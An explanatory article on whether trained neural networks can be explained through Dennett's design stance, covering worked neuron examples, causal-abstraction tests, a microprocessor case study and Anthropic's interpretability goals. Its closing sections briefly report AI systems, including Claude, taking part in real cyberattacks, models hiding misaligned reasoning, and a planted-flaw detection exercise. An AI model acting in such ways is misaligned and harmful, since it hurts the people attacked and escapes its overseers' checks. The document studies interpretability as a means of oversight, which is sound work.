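# The design stance for neural networks: can a trained network be explained by how it is built?

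## Three kinds of explanation and how a neural network is made

The design stance is a way of predicting and explaining what a thing does from its purpose and how its parts serve that purpose. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named it and contrasted it with the physical stance, which uses a thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics, and the intentional stance, which treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Most everyday explanations of machines are design explanations. For example, a mechanic can explain that an engine overheats because the water pump has failed, without describing the engine's molecules.

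An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, using numbers that no person picked. Engineers set up an automatic process, called training, that adjusts those numbers until the outputs are good. Today's chatbots run on very large neural networks. These networks are an awkward case for the design stance because, although people build them on purpose, nobody planned the parts that produce their outputs.

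### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the stances with the example of an opponent trying to predict a chess computer's next move. An opponent who has the program can work out the move by following its instructions, as long as nothing in the machine breaks. This is the design stance. For Dennett, a design divides a system into parts that each have a function, and the predictor assumes that every part performs its function. A radio engineer reads a wiring diagram this way. The division can be coarse or fine. At successively finer levels, the same chess computer consists of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, multipliers and dividers, or transistors and switches.

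From the physical stance, the opponent would trace the electrical effects of each keystroke through the machine until it printed a reply. This would work in principle, but Dennett called it "a pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that the computer will not answer because it has no power.

The opponent's remaining option is to work out the best move, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has, and expect the computer to make it. In doing so, the opponent takes the intentional stance and assumes that the computer works as its makers intended and that they made it well enough to find good moves.

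Ten years later, Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), later the second chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), used an alarm clock to show how much effort the design stance saves. Almost anyone can tell when the clock will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, or whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. Someone who wants a more exact prediction can examine the gears and still ignore what metal they are made of. But if the clock is filled with liquid helium, only physics can predict what it will do.

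The design and intentional stances require less calculation than the physical stance, but they rest on extra assumptions that can be false. A physical prediction needs only the laws of nature and an accurate account of the thing's present state, and the usual obstacle is the amount of calculation. A design prediction also assumes that the parts work, so it fails when one malfunctions. An intentional prediction can fail even when every part works, because the design itself may be poor. For example, a chess program that takes every free pawn, even when the pawn is a trap, can run exactly as its author wrote it and still surprise an opponent who expected the best move. According to Dennett, the opponent takes the intentional stance, the person who redesigns the computer takes the design stance, and the repairman takes the physical stance.

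Explaining a system above the level of physics saves effort and can also show which of its details matter, something a perfect physical prediction can omit. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from particles alone. They would foresee the exact finger motions of a stockbroker dialing to order 500 shares, but miss that countless other motions, by other people, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. Similarly, he wrote that nobody understands an engine without seeing that various devices could replace the spark plug and leave the engine running as before.

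Dennett also did not think that explanation should stop at beliefs and desires, even when they predict behavior well. A theorist who explains a brain by the signals and commands inside it relies on what Dennett called "a loan of intelligence", because something must read the signals and obey the commands. The theorist still has to find mechanisms that do this without any intelligence of their own, which means moving to the design stance.

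### Design without a designer

Dennett also applied the design stance to hearts, kidneys and plants. He called them designed systems, although he believed that natural selection had produced them and nobody had designed them. The title of his 2009 essay, *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, comes from Robert MacKenzie, a critic who protested in 1868 that on Darwin's theory the maker of a flawless machine need not understand how to build one. Dennett thought this summary was accurate and saw nothing wrong with what it described. He compared a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis fly larva uses to collect food from water. The two share many features, for much the same reasons. The makers of lobster traps can state most of their reasons, and do so in patent applications. The reasons for the sieve's shape are not present in the larva's brain or in the process of selection, but they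 still explain the shape.

*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (*Synthese*, 2013) argues that Dennett's term "design stance" covers two stances, one that describes a thing through a designer's intentions and one that describes it through its function alone. The two give the same result for an alarm clock, but only the description by function is available for a kidney.

An artifact's function can sometimes be established even when there is no maker to ask. *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (Dennett, 1990) discusses the Antikythera mechanism, an intricate set of bronze gears found in 1900 in an ancient Greek shipwreck. Scholars calculated how fast its wheels turned and found that the periods matched what the Greeks knew of the planets' motions. It was almost certainly a planetarium, and Dennett's proof is that it would have been a good one. Recovering a design from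 the finished system in this way is called reverse engineering.

The method has a well-known weakness, which the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised against the study of adaptations. A clever person can always invent a purpose for a trait, and a plausible story is not proof. Dennett granted this, but replied that a story about function implies other claims, some of which may turn out false, and that biologists learn most when one does. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, an article on natural purpose, gives a milder reading of his talk of design in nature, classing it as useful "as if" language, a shorthand for mechanical processes too long to spell out each time.

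Makers can lose track of their own designs. In the same 1990 essay, Dennett described a robot whose design has changed in response to its surroundings, in ways its builders did not foresee and "can no longer decipher". Their old blueprints are still evidence about the robot, but someone who studies what it does now may understand its internal states better than the builders do.

### What a neuron computes

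A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each layer takes its inputs from earlier ones. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule turns any negative sum into zero.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, which it multiplies by 1 and −1 before adding the results. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the sum is 3 − 1 = 2, and the neuron passes on 2. If they are 1 and 4, the sum is −3, and it passes on 0. The multipliers 1 and −1 are parameters called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed when the network is in use. Most neurons also add a constant to the sum, which is another parameter. The outputs 2 and 0 are activations, which the network computes anew for every input.

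In functional terms, this neuron measures how far the first number exceeds the second. That quantity is a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. A single neuron represents this feature, but other features may be spread over many neurons as a direction, which is a particular set of proportions between their activations.

If we add a second neuron with the weights reversed, −1 and 1, and an output that adds the two activations, the network computes the distance between two numbers. Inputs of 3 and 1 produce activations of 2 and 0 and an output of 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 produce activations of 0 and 3 and an output of 3. The two neurons and their connections form a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. One neuron handles the cases where the first number is larger, and the other handles the cases where the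 second is. Anyone who understands this can give the network's answer for a new pair of numbers without working through the weights. They can also predict that if the second neuron stopped working, the output would be 0 whenever the second number was larger.

The same circuit can have different parameters. If we double the four weights that lead into the neurons and halve the two that lead out to the sum, the output stays the same for every possible input. This changes all the numbers but leaves the design the same, much as with the spark plug.

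Taking the physical stance toward a network means predicting its output from these raw numbers and the arithmetic. The chip's electronics are a lower level of description, but nobody needs to consider them as long as the chip works.

### How training sets the numbers

Suppose the first neuron begins with weights of 0.5 and −0.5, and the right answer for inputs of 3 and 1 is 2. The neuron gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. To improve it, engineers need an objective, a formula that scores how bad an answer is. If the objective is the square of the error, the score here is 1. Calculus gives the rate at which the score changes as each weight changes, which is −6 for the first weight and −2 for the second. Both rates are negative, so raising either weight will lower the score.

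The standard method, gradient descent, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the score, and the step is larger the more steeply the score changes with that weight. If the engineers set the step size at 0.05, the weights rise by 0.3 and 0.1, to 0.8 and −0.4. The output for inputs 3 and 1 is then 2.4 − 0.4 = 2, which is correct.

But the neuron still doesn't subtract. Given 5 and 4, it produces 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, where subtraction would give 1. It takes more examples to push the weights towards 1 and −1. Until then, the neuron can fit the training example perfectly while following a rule that nobody intended and that isn't written in either the objective or the training method.

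A language model is a network that engineers train on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network replaces each token with a list of numbers. The network then processes these lists according to its architecture, the fixed plan of layers and connections. Nearly all large language models use a version of the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Some of its layers consist of thousands of neurons like those above, which process each position in the text separately. Attention layers between them carry information from one position to another. At each position, attention gives every token up to that point a share, with the shares adding up to 1, and uses the shares to take a weighted average of numbers computed from those tokens. For example, if two tokens have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and numbers of 4 and −2, the average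 is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−2) = 3.4. The shares are activations, which change with every text, and the parameters determine how the network calculates them.

The network's final output is a probability for every token that could come next. In the first and usually longest stage of training, the penalty to be minimized is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually followed. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.61; at 0.8 it would be about 0.22. The parameters start out random. Backpropagation calculates how the penalty changes with each parameter, gradient descent adjusts them all to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. Developers then usually train the model further on sample conversations, people's ratings of its answers, or automatic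 checks of whether an answer is correct.

### The recipe and the program

Engineers choose the architecture, the training data, the objective, the step size and when to stop training, and they write these choices in code that other engineers can read. Some facts about the finished model follow directly from that code. In a standard language model, for example, no information can pass from a later token back to an earlier one, because the architecture has no connection that would carry it. This is a design explanation in the fullest sense, because a designer left out that connection for a reason. But the engineers do not choose the values of the weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions. So they also do not decide which features the model represents, or which circuits it uses to complete a line of verse or add two numbers.

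Dennett made a similar distinction when he asked why it works to treat a thermostat or a person as a rational agent. One answer is that engineers designed the thermostat well and evolution designed people well, which he considered true but hardly informative. The other answer describes how the machinery works. This is easy to find for a thermostat, but for a person, he wrote in 1981, "We just do not know." For a language model, "gradient descent trained it to predict text" is an answer of the first kind. *Making the "stance" explicit*, a forum post that applies Dennett's scheme to AI, observes that people who call a model "just a text predictor" are right about what its makers trained it to do, but also imply that no other explanation is worth looking for.

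In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) contrast a language model with a mechanical clock, which a curious person can open and watch at work. They argue that inspecting a language model's objective, architecture or parameters will not reveal how it manages difficult tasks. Even a complete mathematical description of the model would not, on its own, explain what it does in a given situation. Dennett made the underlying distinction in 1971, when he noted that a diagram is not a design if it carries no information about the functions of its elements. A file of weights is a diagram of this sort, because it records every connection but not the function of any part.

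The chess computers of 1971 had also grown too complex for their designers to predict, but those designers could at least consult a program that people had written. The makers of a language model have the full training recipe and every number that training produced, but they have no equivalent of that program, which would describe the parts those numbers form and what each part does. Can anyone recover such a description from the numbers, and would it be a design in Dennett's sense?

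## What an explanation by design would have to show

The design stance does not require knowing a system's parameters. In Dennett's examples, a clock user looks only at the outside of the clock, and a typist can predict, without knowing about the levers inside, that a bell will ring as the typewriter carriage nears the margin. So the number of weights in a language model does not rule out a design explanation of it. But the clock supports two kinds of design explanation, which differ greatly in how well they work for a trained network. A user predicts the clock's behavior from what it is for, while a repairer also needs to know what its parts do.

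### The user and the repairer

The user's explanation works because a clockmaker decided what the clock should do, built a mechanism to do it and checked that it did. A language model has a training objective instead of such a specification, and many different rules can score well on the same examples. A user who expected the neuron with weights of 0.8 and −0.4 to subtract would be right about its one training example and wrong about the inputs 5 and 4. A company can write down how it wants its chatbot to behave, which is more informative than the objective. But nobody built the model's parts to match that document, and people can find out whether training achieved it only by examining the finished model.

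The user's explanation still works where a model has a good record. People can safely predict that a language model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", or that a good translation program will turn an ordinary English sentence into acceptable French. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares this trust to trust in an oracle. An oracle gives no reasons, so the only grounds for believing it are external, such as its past success or knowledge of its training. Those grounds weaken as inputs become less like the ones on record. They also don't show how the model will go wrong or why it gave a particular answer.

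Dennett's repairman takes the physical stance, but he also has to know what the broken part was supposed to do, which is a fact about the design. In a 2002 essay that asked whether a biologist could fix a radio, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik treated the ability to repair a system as the test of understanding it. Jonas and Kording (2017) apply this test to the brain in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, where understanding a region means being able to describe its inputs, its outputs and the steps between them so accurately that an artificial part could replace it.

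The neuroscientist David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which people can understand a machine that processes information. The computational level is what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level is the steps it follows and how it represents the information, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. In a cash register, the computational level is addition, the algorithmic level is adding digits from the right and carrying, and the implementation level is the wheels or chips inside. The clock user understands the clock only at the computational level. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a neural network's implementation level consists of multiplications with the weights and the hardware that performs them, and researchers already know essentially everything about it. A repairer's explanation of a network belongs mainly to the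 algorithmic level, but nobody wrote down the steps the network follows.

### Four tests

An explanation that would satisfy a repairer has to pass four tests. Philosophers of science and interpretability researchers have argued for each of them, though usually not as a set.

The explanation must name parts of the network and give each a causal role. In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins defines a part's function as what it contributes to some ability of the whole system, whatever the part's origin, so a neuron can have a function that nobody intended. He also thought that an analysis explains more when the parts' abilities are simpler than the ability they explain, and different in kind. Explaining a translation model by pointing to a part that translates leaves the ability to translate unexplained, which makes it one of Dennett's loans of intelligence. Ayonrinde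 and Jaburi add that the parts must be real components of the model rather than convenient fictions, and that a correlation between a part and the output is not enough.

A list of parts is not an explanation, so the explanation must also describe how the parts combine. The new mechanists, philosophers who study explanation in fields such as biology, break this work into stages, which Rabiza (2026) applies to neural networks in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Researchers divide an ability into simpler operations, find the component that performs each one, and put the components back together in a model that reproduces the behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. They also distinguish an explanation that matches the model's outputs from one that matches its steps. Suppose that two networks add three numbers, one by starting with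 the first two and the other by starting with the last two. An account of the first network predicts every output of the second but is wrong about how the second one works.

The third test is coverage, the share of the behavior that the explanation accounts for. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver call a description a "mechanism sketch" if it includes parts that nobody has worked out yet. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver later argued that functional analyses like Cummins's are mechanism sketches until someone finds the components that perform the functions. A sketch can be true and useful, but it won't help someone repair a fault in a part it leaves unexplained.

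Anyone can achieve full coverage by copying out all the weights, so the explanation must also be short. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats reverse engineering as a summary that is both faithful and concise. Shortness alone is not enough because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, compressing a file does not generally make its contents easier to understand. They also think that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing something about a safety-critical system requires a more precise explanation than monitoring or steering a model.

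Finally, the explanation must predict what the network will do with new inputs, including when it will fail. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares fitting known observations to a network's score on its training data, and predicting new ones to its score on held-out test data. An explanation can fit every known case if it adds an exception for each surprise. To guard against this, the paper subtracts a measure of the explanation's complexity from a measure of its fit, so an extra exception counts as an improvement only if the gain in fit outweighs the added complexity.

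Failures are an especially good test of whether a trained network can be explained by its design, because its parts do not wear out. A stopped clock has usually broken, but when a network gives a wrong answer, every neuron has normally computed exactly what its weights specify, so the mistake comes from the design that training produced. A person who knows that a neuron computes 0.8 times the first number minus 0.4 times the second can predict its exact error on 5 and 4.

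The explanation of the two-neuron circuit that measures the distance between two numbers passes all four tests. It gives each neuron a role, explains how the output combines them, covers every pair of numbers and predicts the errors that follow if one neuron stops working. Nobody can check such claims by eye in bigger networks, so researchers have had to turn the tests into measurements.

### Swapping activations

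Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that tests the parts and their combination together. They illustrate it with an imaginary network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. The researchers first write their hypothesis as a small program, which adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. They guess where the network stores the intermediate sum, for example in a certain group of neurons. Then they run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record that group's activations. Finally, they run it on 1, 2 and 3 but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones, a swap called an interchange intervention. If the group stores the sum of the first two numbers, the network should now add the 9 from the first run to the 3 from the second and answer 12. If the group plays no part in the calculation, the answer will still be 6.

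One success is weak evidence, because a group that held the sum of the last two numbers would also lead to 12 (1 + 5 + 6). Recording the activations from 4, 5 and 9 instead would separate the two hypotheses. The output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 if the group holds the sum of the first two numbers, and 1 + 5 + 9 = 15 if it holds the sum of the last two. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if it is a simpler causal model that responds to every such intervention as the network does. Establishing this requires checking every ordered pair of inputs, and three digits allow 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs.

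Real networks rarely match a program every time. Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using artificial sentences full of words like "every", "some" and "not". One network, based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, judged 88% of the test cases correctly, while the other, which had an older architecture, got 46% right. They hypothesized that the networks follow a tree-shaped procedure that compares matching phrases and works up to the whole sentences.

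For each step of the procedure, the team tried a million swaps among 1,000 examples and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. Each set had to include at least one swap that should change the answer, because a location with no role would pass every swap that should leave the answer unchanged. For almost every step, the BERT network matched the procedure on a substantial set of examples. The sets for the other network were much smaller. This is good evidence that the BERT network had learned something like the procedure, but the explanation holds only for the examples in those sets.

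The experiment also showed why the test has to be causal. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. At nearly every location the team examined in the BERT network, probes could read how the objects of the two sentences were related. The swaps showed that the network used this information at only a few of those locations.

Later work made the method more flexible. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures a partial match by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the program agree. It also covers features spread over many neurons, as does *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Suppose a network stores one feature in the sum of two neurons' activations and another in their difference. Activations of 5 and 1 have a sum of 6 and a difference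 of 4. To replace only the first feature with its value from a run where the sum was 8, researchers change the sum and keep the difference at 4, which gives activations of 6 and 2.

### Measuring coverage

A program can pass the swapping test for one task in a network that also does a thousand others. To measure coverage, researchers substitute their explanation for a part of the network and see how well the altered network still works. For a language model, they usually look at the average penalty for its next-token predictions, called the loss. They compare the original loss with the loss after the substitution. As a baseline, they also measure the loss after an ablation, in which they remove the part altogether, for example by setting its activations to zero. The score is the loss recovered:

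loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the explanation substituted) ÷ (ablated loss − original loss)

If the ablated loss is 10.0, the loss with the explanation is 2.3 and the original loss is 2.0, the score is 7.7 ÷ 8.0, or about 96%.

The remaining 0.3 can still be a large loss of ability. Most of the fall from 10 usually comes early in training, when a model learns which words are common and which tend to occur together, and harder skills may lower the average only slightly. The average also doesn't show which predictions got worse. A gap of 0.3 could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or unchanged predictions for 97% of tokens and a penalty 10 points higher for the other 3%, which might all belong to a single skill, such as arithmetic.

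The percentage also depends on how badly the ablation damages the model. Suppose the researchers overwrite the part with its average activations instead of zeros, and the loss rises only to 4.0. The same explanation now recovers 1.7 ÷ 2.0, or 85%. Because the loss depends only on outputs, a high score does not show that the explanation goes through the same steps as the part it replaced. A more demanding measure is how short a proof of the model's performance an explanation makes possible, but researchers have mostly used it on very small networks.

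### A chip with a known design

Nobody can check an explanation of a trained network against the true design. Jonas and Kording therefore tested neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This microprocessor was used in the Commodore 64 home computer, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections accurately enough to run old video games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviors.

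They disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for just one. The transistors do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game, but a scientist who did not know the design might conclude from these results that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors.

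Other methods were no more successful. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had brain-like rhythms, but these were by-products of the computation. A search for a few patterns underlying all the activity picked out the clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. But none of the methods led to the account engineering students learn, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders belong to a unit that does arithmetic on stored numbers.

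Jonas and Kording could predict everything the chip did by simulating it from its wiring. They were predicting from the physical stance, and the simulation identified no functional parts. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies the study to AI systems, notes that a complete wiring diagram shows which parts can influence each other. Disabling transistors identified parts that mattered but suggested the wrong roles for them.

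Critics have questioned how much the failure proves. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017) objects that the experiment mixed up levels. It compares judging a chip by whether it can run *Donkey Kong* to damaging someone's brain and testing only whether they can still play the game, and argues that testing the chip's general computing functions would have been more relevant. Jonas and Kording had partly conceded this, writing that they would have learned more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them.

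In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues took the study as support for analyzing behavior closely enough to propose an algorithm before looking for the parts that carry it out. They argued that knowing how to change a system is not the same as understanding it, and cited Marr's remark that trying to understand perception by studying neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying feathers. Geiger and colleagues' method follows the order they recommend, since it starts from a program and searches the network for a match. The difficulty is finding the right program to test. Jonas and Kording warned that the range of possible models of a brain is enormous, and that guessing and checking may never succeed if the brain is not simple.

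In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, the neuroscientists Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) looked for a flaw in disabling one part at a time. Their small neural network averaged 337 points at *Space Invaders*, compared with 148 for random moves. Removing one particular neuron and all 11 of its connections made little difference, but removing only its connection to itself did more harm than removing any other single connection. When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed many different combinations of neurons and averaged the difference each neuron made, the same neuron was the most important in the network. Disabling one part at a time can therefore miss a crucial part, even in a tiny network. The averages showed only how much each neuron contributed. To learn what the important connections did, the researchers had to study the network's workings separately. They found that these connections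 let two neurons suppress each other and themselves.

Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain can be summarized as a hierarchy of modules, a doubt that better experiments would not remove. A description of what each of the chip's modules does and how they connect might satisfy an engineer, but only because the chip's designers divided it into modules. The same doubt applies to a trained network, because its designers did not divide its learned computation into modules.

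## The view that trained networks can be fully reverse-engineered

Some researchers believe that training produces understandable parts that nobody planned, and that people could eventually identify all of them. Their field is mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behavior by finding its internal parts and their causal roles. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as the outline a programmer writes before a program. However, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) found in their literature survey, *Unboxing the Black Box*, that most current research deals only with fragments of this task.

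Chris Olah, who worked at Google and OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, has argued for years that researchers should aim to reverse-engineer trained networks completely. His argument starts from ordinary software.

### Weights as machine code

Programmers write source code, in which quantities have names and a trained reader can follow the steps. A program called a compiler then translates the source into a binary, a long series of instructions for the processor that usually keeps few of the names. People who have only the binary can still work out what the program does, although it is slow work. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), matches the parts of a compiled program to those of a neural network:

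| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters |
| Processor | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable | Neuron, or a feature stored as a direction |

Comparing networks to compiled programs suggests how people could understand a network that accepts far too many inputs to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens. Ordinary programs also accept enormous numbers of inputs, and reverse engineers can still understand them because the code is much shorter than a list of everything it does. A network's parameters are also a finite description. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of parameters when Olah wrote, but he pointed out that compiled operating systems are also very large, and that people often manage to understand them eventually.

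The hard part is finding the variables. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. A reverse engineer has to work out which pieces of memory belong together and what each piece represents. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so nobody can interpret the weight without knowing what both activations represent. Olah mentions one exception, transformers that have only attention layers, which Elhage and colleagues had studied in 2021. Researchers can describe every operation in these models in terms of inputs and outputs, which people already understand. For most networks, they have to divide the activations into pieces that make sense separately.

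Olah also answers the worry that a trained network may have no modules. He thinks modules make a program easier to understand, but variables make understanding it possible at all. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he finds the idea of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying". On this view, people could reverse-engineer a network that has nothing like a chip's arithmetic unit, as long as its activations divide into features.

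### A program that nobody wrote

A binary comes from source code that its programmers understood, at least piece by piece, so a readable version is known to exist. The programmers' habits also help the reverse engineer. Olah notes that most bytes of memory represent a single thing, partly because programmers find such layouts easier to think about. No programmer had to keep track of a trained network's activations. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda likens mechanistic interpretability to turning a binary "back to source", but a trained network has no original source code to recover.

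Olah made the same point in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He said that software engineers go from goals to source code to a binary, while training goes straight from an objective to parameters. The field's task, he said, is to produce the missing layer, though he did not mean a translation into a programming language such as Python. "The weights are the code", he told the audience. His example was a neuron that detects cars in images. Its weights make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and he didn't think there was a simpler explanation. To understand the raw weights, a reader only needs to know which earlier neurons detect windows and wheels, and researchers can find that out.

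The study of kidneys is a good reply to the claim that reverse engineering requires an original source, because biologists have worked out what kidneys do without any designer's notes. Olah used cells as an example of something very hard but not impossible to understand. He suspected that any interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, although he admitted he knew little about reverse-engineering ordinary software.

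The reply doesn't guarantee that reverse-engineering will succeed, though. If the weights are the code, a fully labeled copy of a large language model would have hundreds of billions of entries, too many to meet the requirement that an explanation be short. The weights would need to contain enough repetition for a brief description to cover many of them. The activations would also need to divide into features that people can understand. Olah refuses to define features as things humans understand, because he wants to allow for concepts that we lack. So researchers could find every feature in a network and still not know what some of them represent.

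### The three claims of *Zoom In*

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space, that weights connect features into circuits, and that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". They also claimed that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those lasted, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

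The examples came mainly from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. The most thoroughly tested were its curve detectors, families of neurons in which each neuron responds to curves at a different angle. When the researchers generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, they got curves. When they slowly rotated a photograph that activated the neuron, its activation faded and that of the neuron for the next angle rose. They could also trace how the detectors work in the weights. Each detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors that match its angle at every point along the curve, and negative weights from those facing the opposite way.

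The researchers then used their understanding of a curve-detecting circuit to set all the weights of a replacement by hand, and the new neurons behaved much like the old ones. This comes close to passing Jonas and Kording's test of building a working replacement. But the team still didn't know what many of the smaller weights did, and they couldn't rule out that something rare other than a curve also activated the neurons.

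The team had weaker evidence that the same parts recur across networks, and called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in several image networks with different architectures. They had also repeatedly seen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other. These neurons help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. If the same parts did not recur, circuits research could continue, but researchers would have to pick a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

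The claim about features also had a known difficulty. One InceptionV1 neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. To explain such neurons, the team proposed superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. In his 2023 talk, Olah said that the field's value for safety might depend on solving this problem. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), his former co-author Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable after all.

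### Access, repetition and labor

Supporters also point out that a network is much easier to study than a brain, and Olah listed the advantages in his talk. Researchers can record every neuron's activation for as many inputs as they like without damaging anything. They know the exact strength of every connection, can change any connection, and can give colleagues an identical copy of the network to check the results. But Jonas and Kording had most of these advantages with their simulated chip, and their methods still failed to recover its design. Even with this access, researchers have to think of the right hypothesis to test.

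The structure of a network may help researchers reverse-engineer it. A network has a limited number of neurons, so training should tend to favor parts that serve many purposes. In InceptionV1, later detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes all use the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues also kept finding the same patterns of connection, which they called motifs. In one motif, the weights rotate along with the angle that a neuron detects, so one description covers the whole family of neurons. In another, the network handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines the results. If motifs like these are common in language models, a complete explanation could be much shorter than the list of weights. In a 2023 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, Olah also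 expected researchers to find larger structures once they understood the small ones.

Even so, reverse-engineering a whole network would take a lot of work. *Zoom In* raised the possibility of people spending thousands of hours tracing the neurons of one image model, and a large language model would take far longer. Olah said in 2023 that he worried less about scale than about superposition, partly because AI could automate much of the analysis. Anthropic has since used AI to label features, and Cammarata describes running experiments "at agentic scale".

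### Amodei's target

Olah wants a full explanation because it might let developers say that a model will never deliberately do a certain thing in any situation. His best guess at how to show this was to establish that the model has no features that would take part in doing it deliberately. Explaining 95% of a model would not be enough, because the dangerous feature might be in the other 5% and activate only rarely. Olah called this aim "very ambitious and wild and kind of crazy" and said that nobody was close to it.

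In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, set an easier target. He wanted an "MRI for AI" that would have a high probability of revealing many kinds of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that let users get around its safeguards. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, so Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

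Part of Amodei's optimism came from an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic had also found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. But Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be 3% of them or less.

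Anthropic could reach Amodei's target without fully reverse-engineering any model, much as a doctor can find a tumor on a scan without knowing how the brain works. Its interpretability team has since moved in this direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, it had turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behavior and monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words.

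One reason for the change was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their output. Another was that Claude and other AI systems had behaved badly outside the laboratory, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems, and Anthropic needed to know why. The team had to investigate these incidents after they happened, which suggests that in December 2026 interpretability was not yet reliably detecting most problems in advance.

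### Gao's defense of the ambitious goal

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published the same month by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, argued for keeping the original goal. Gao described this as his personal opinion.

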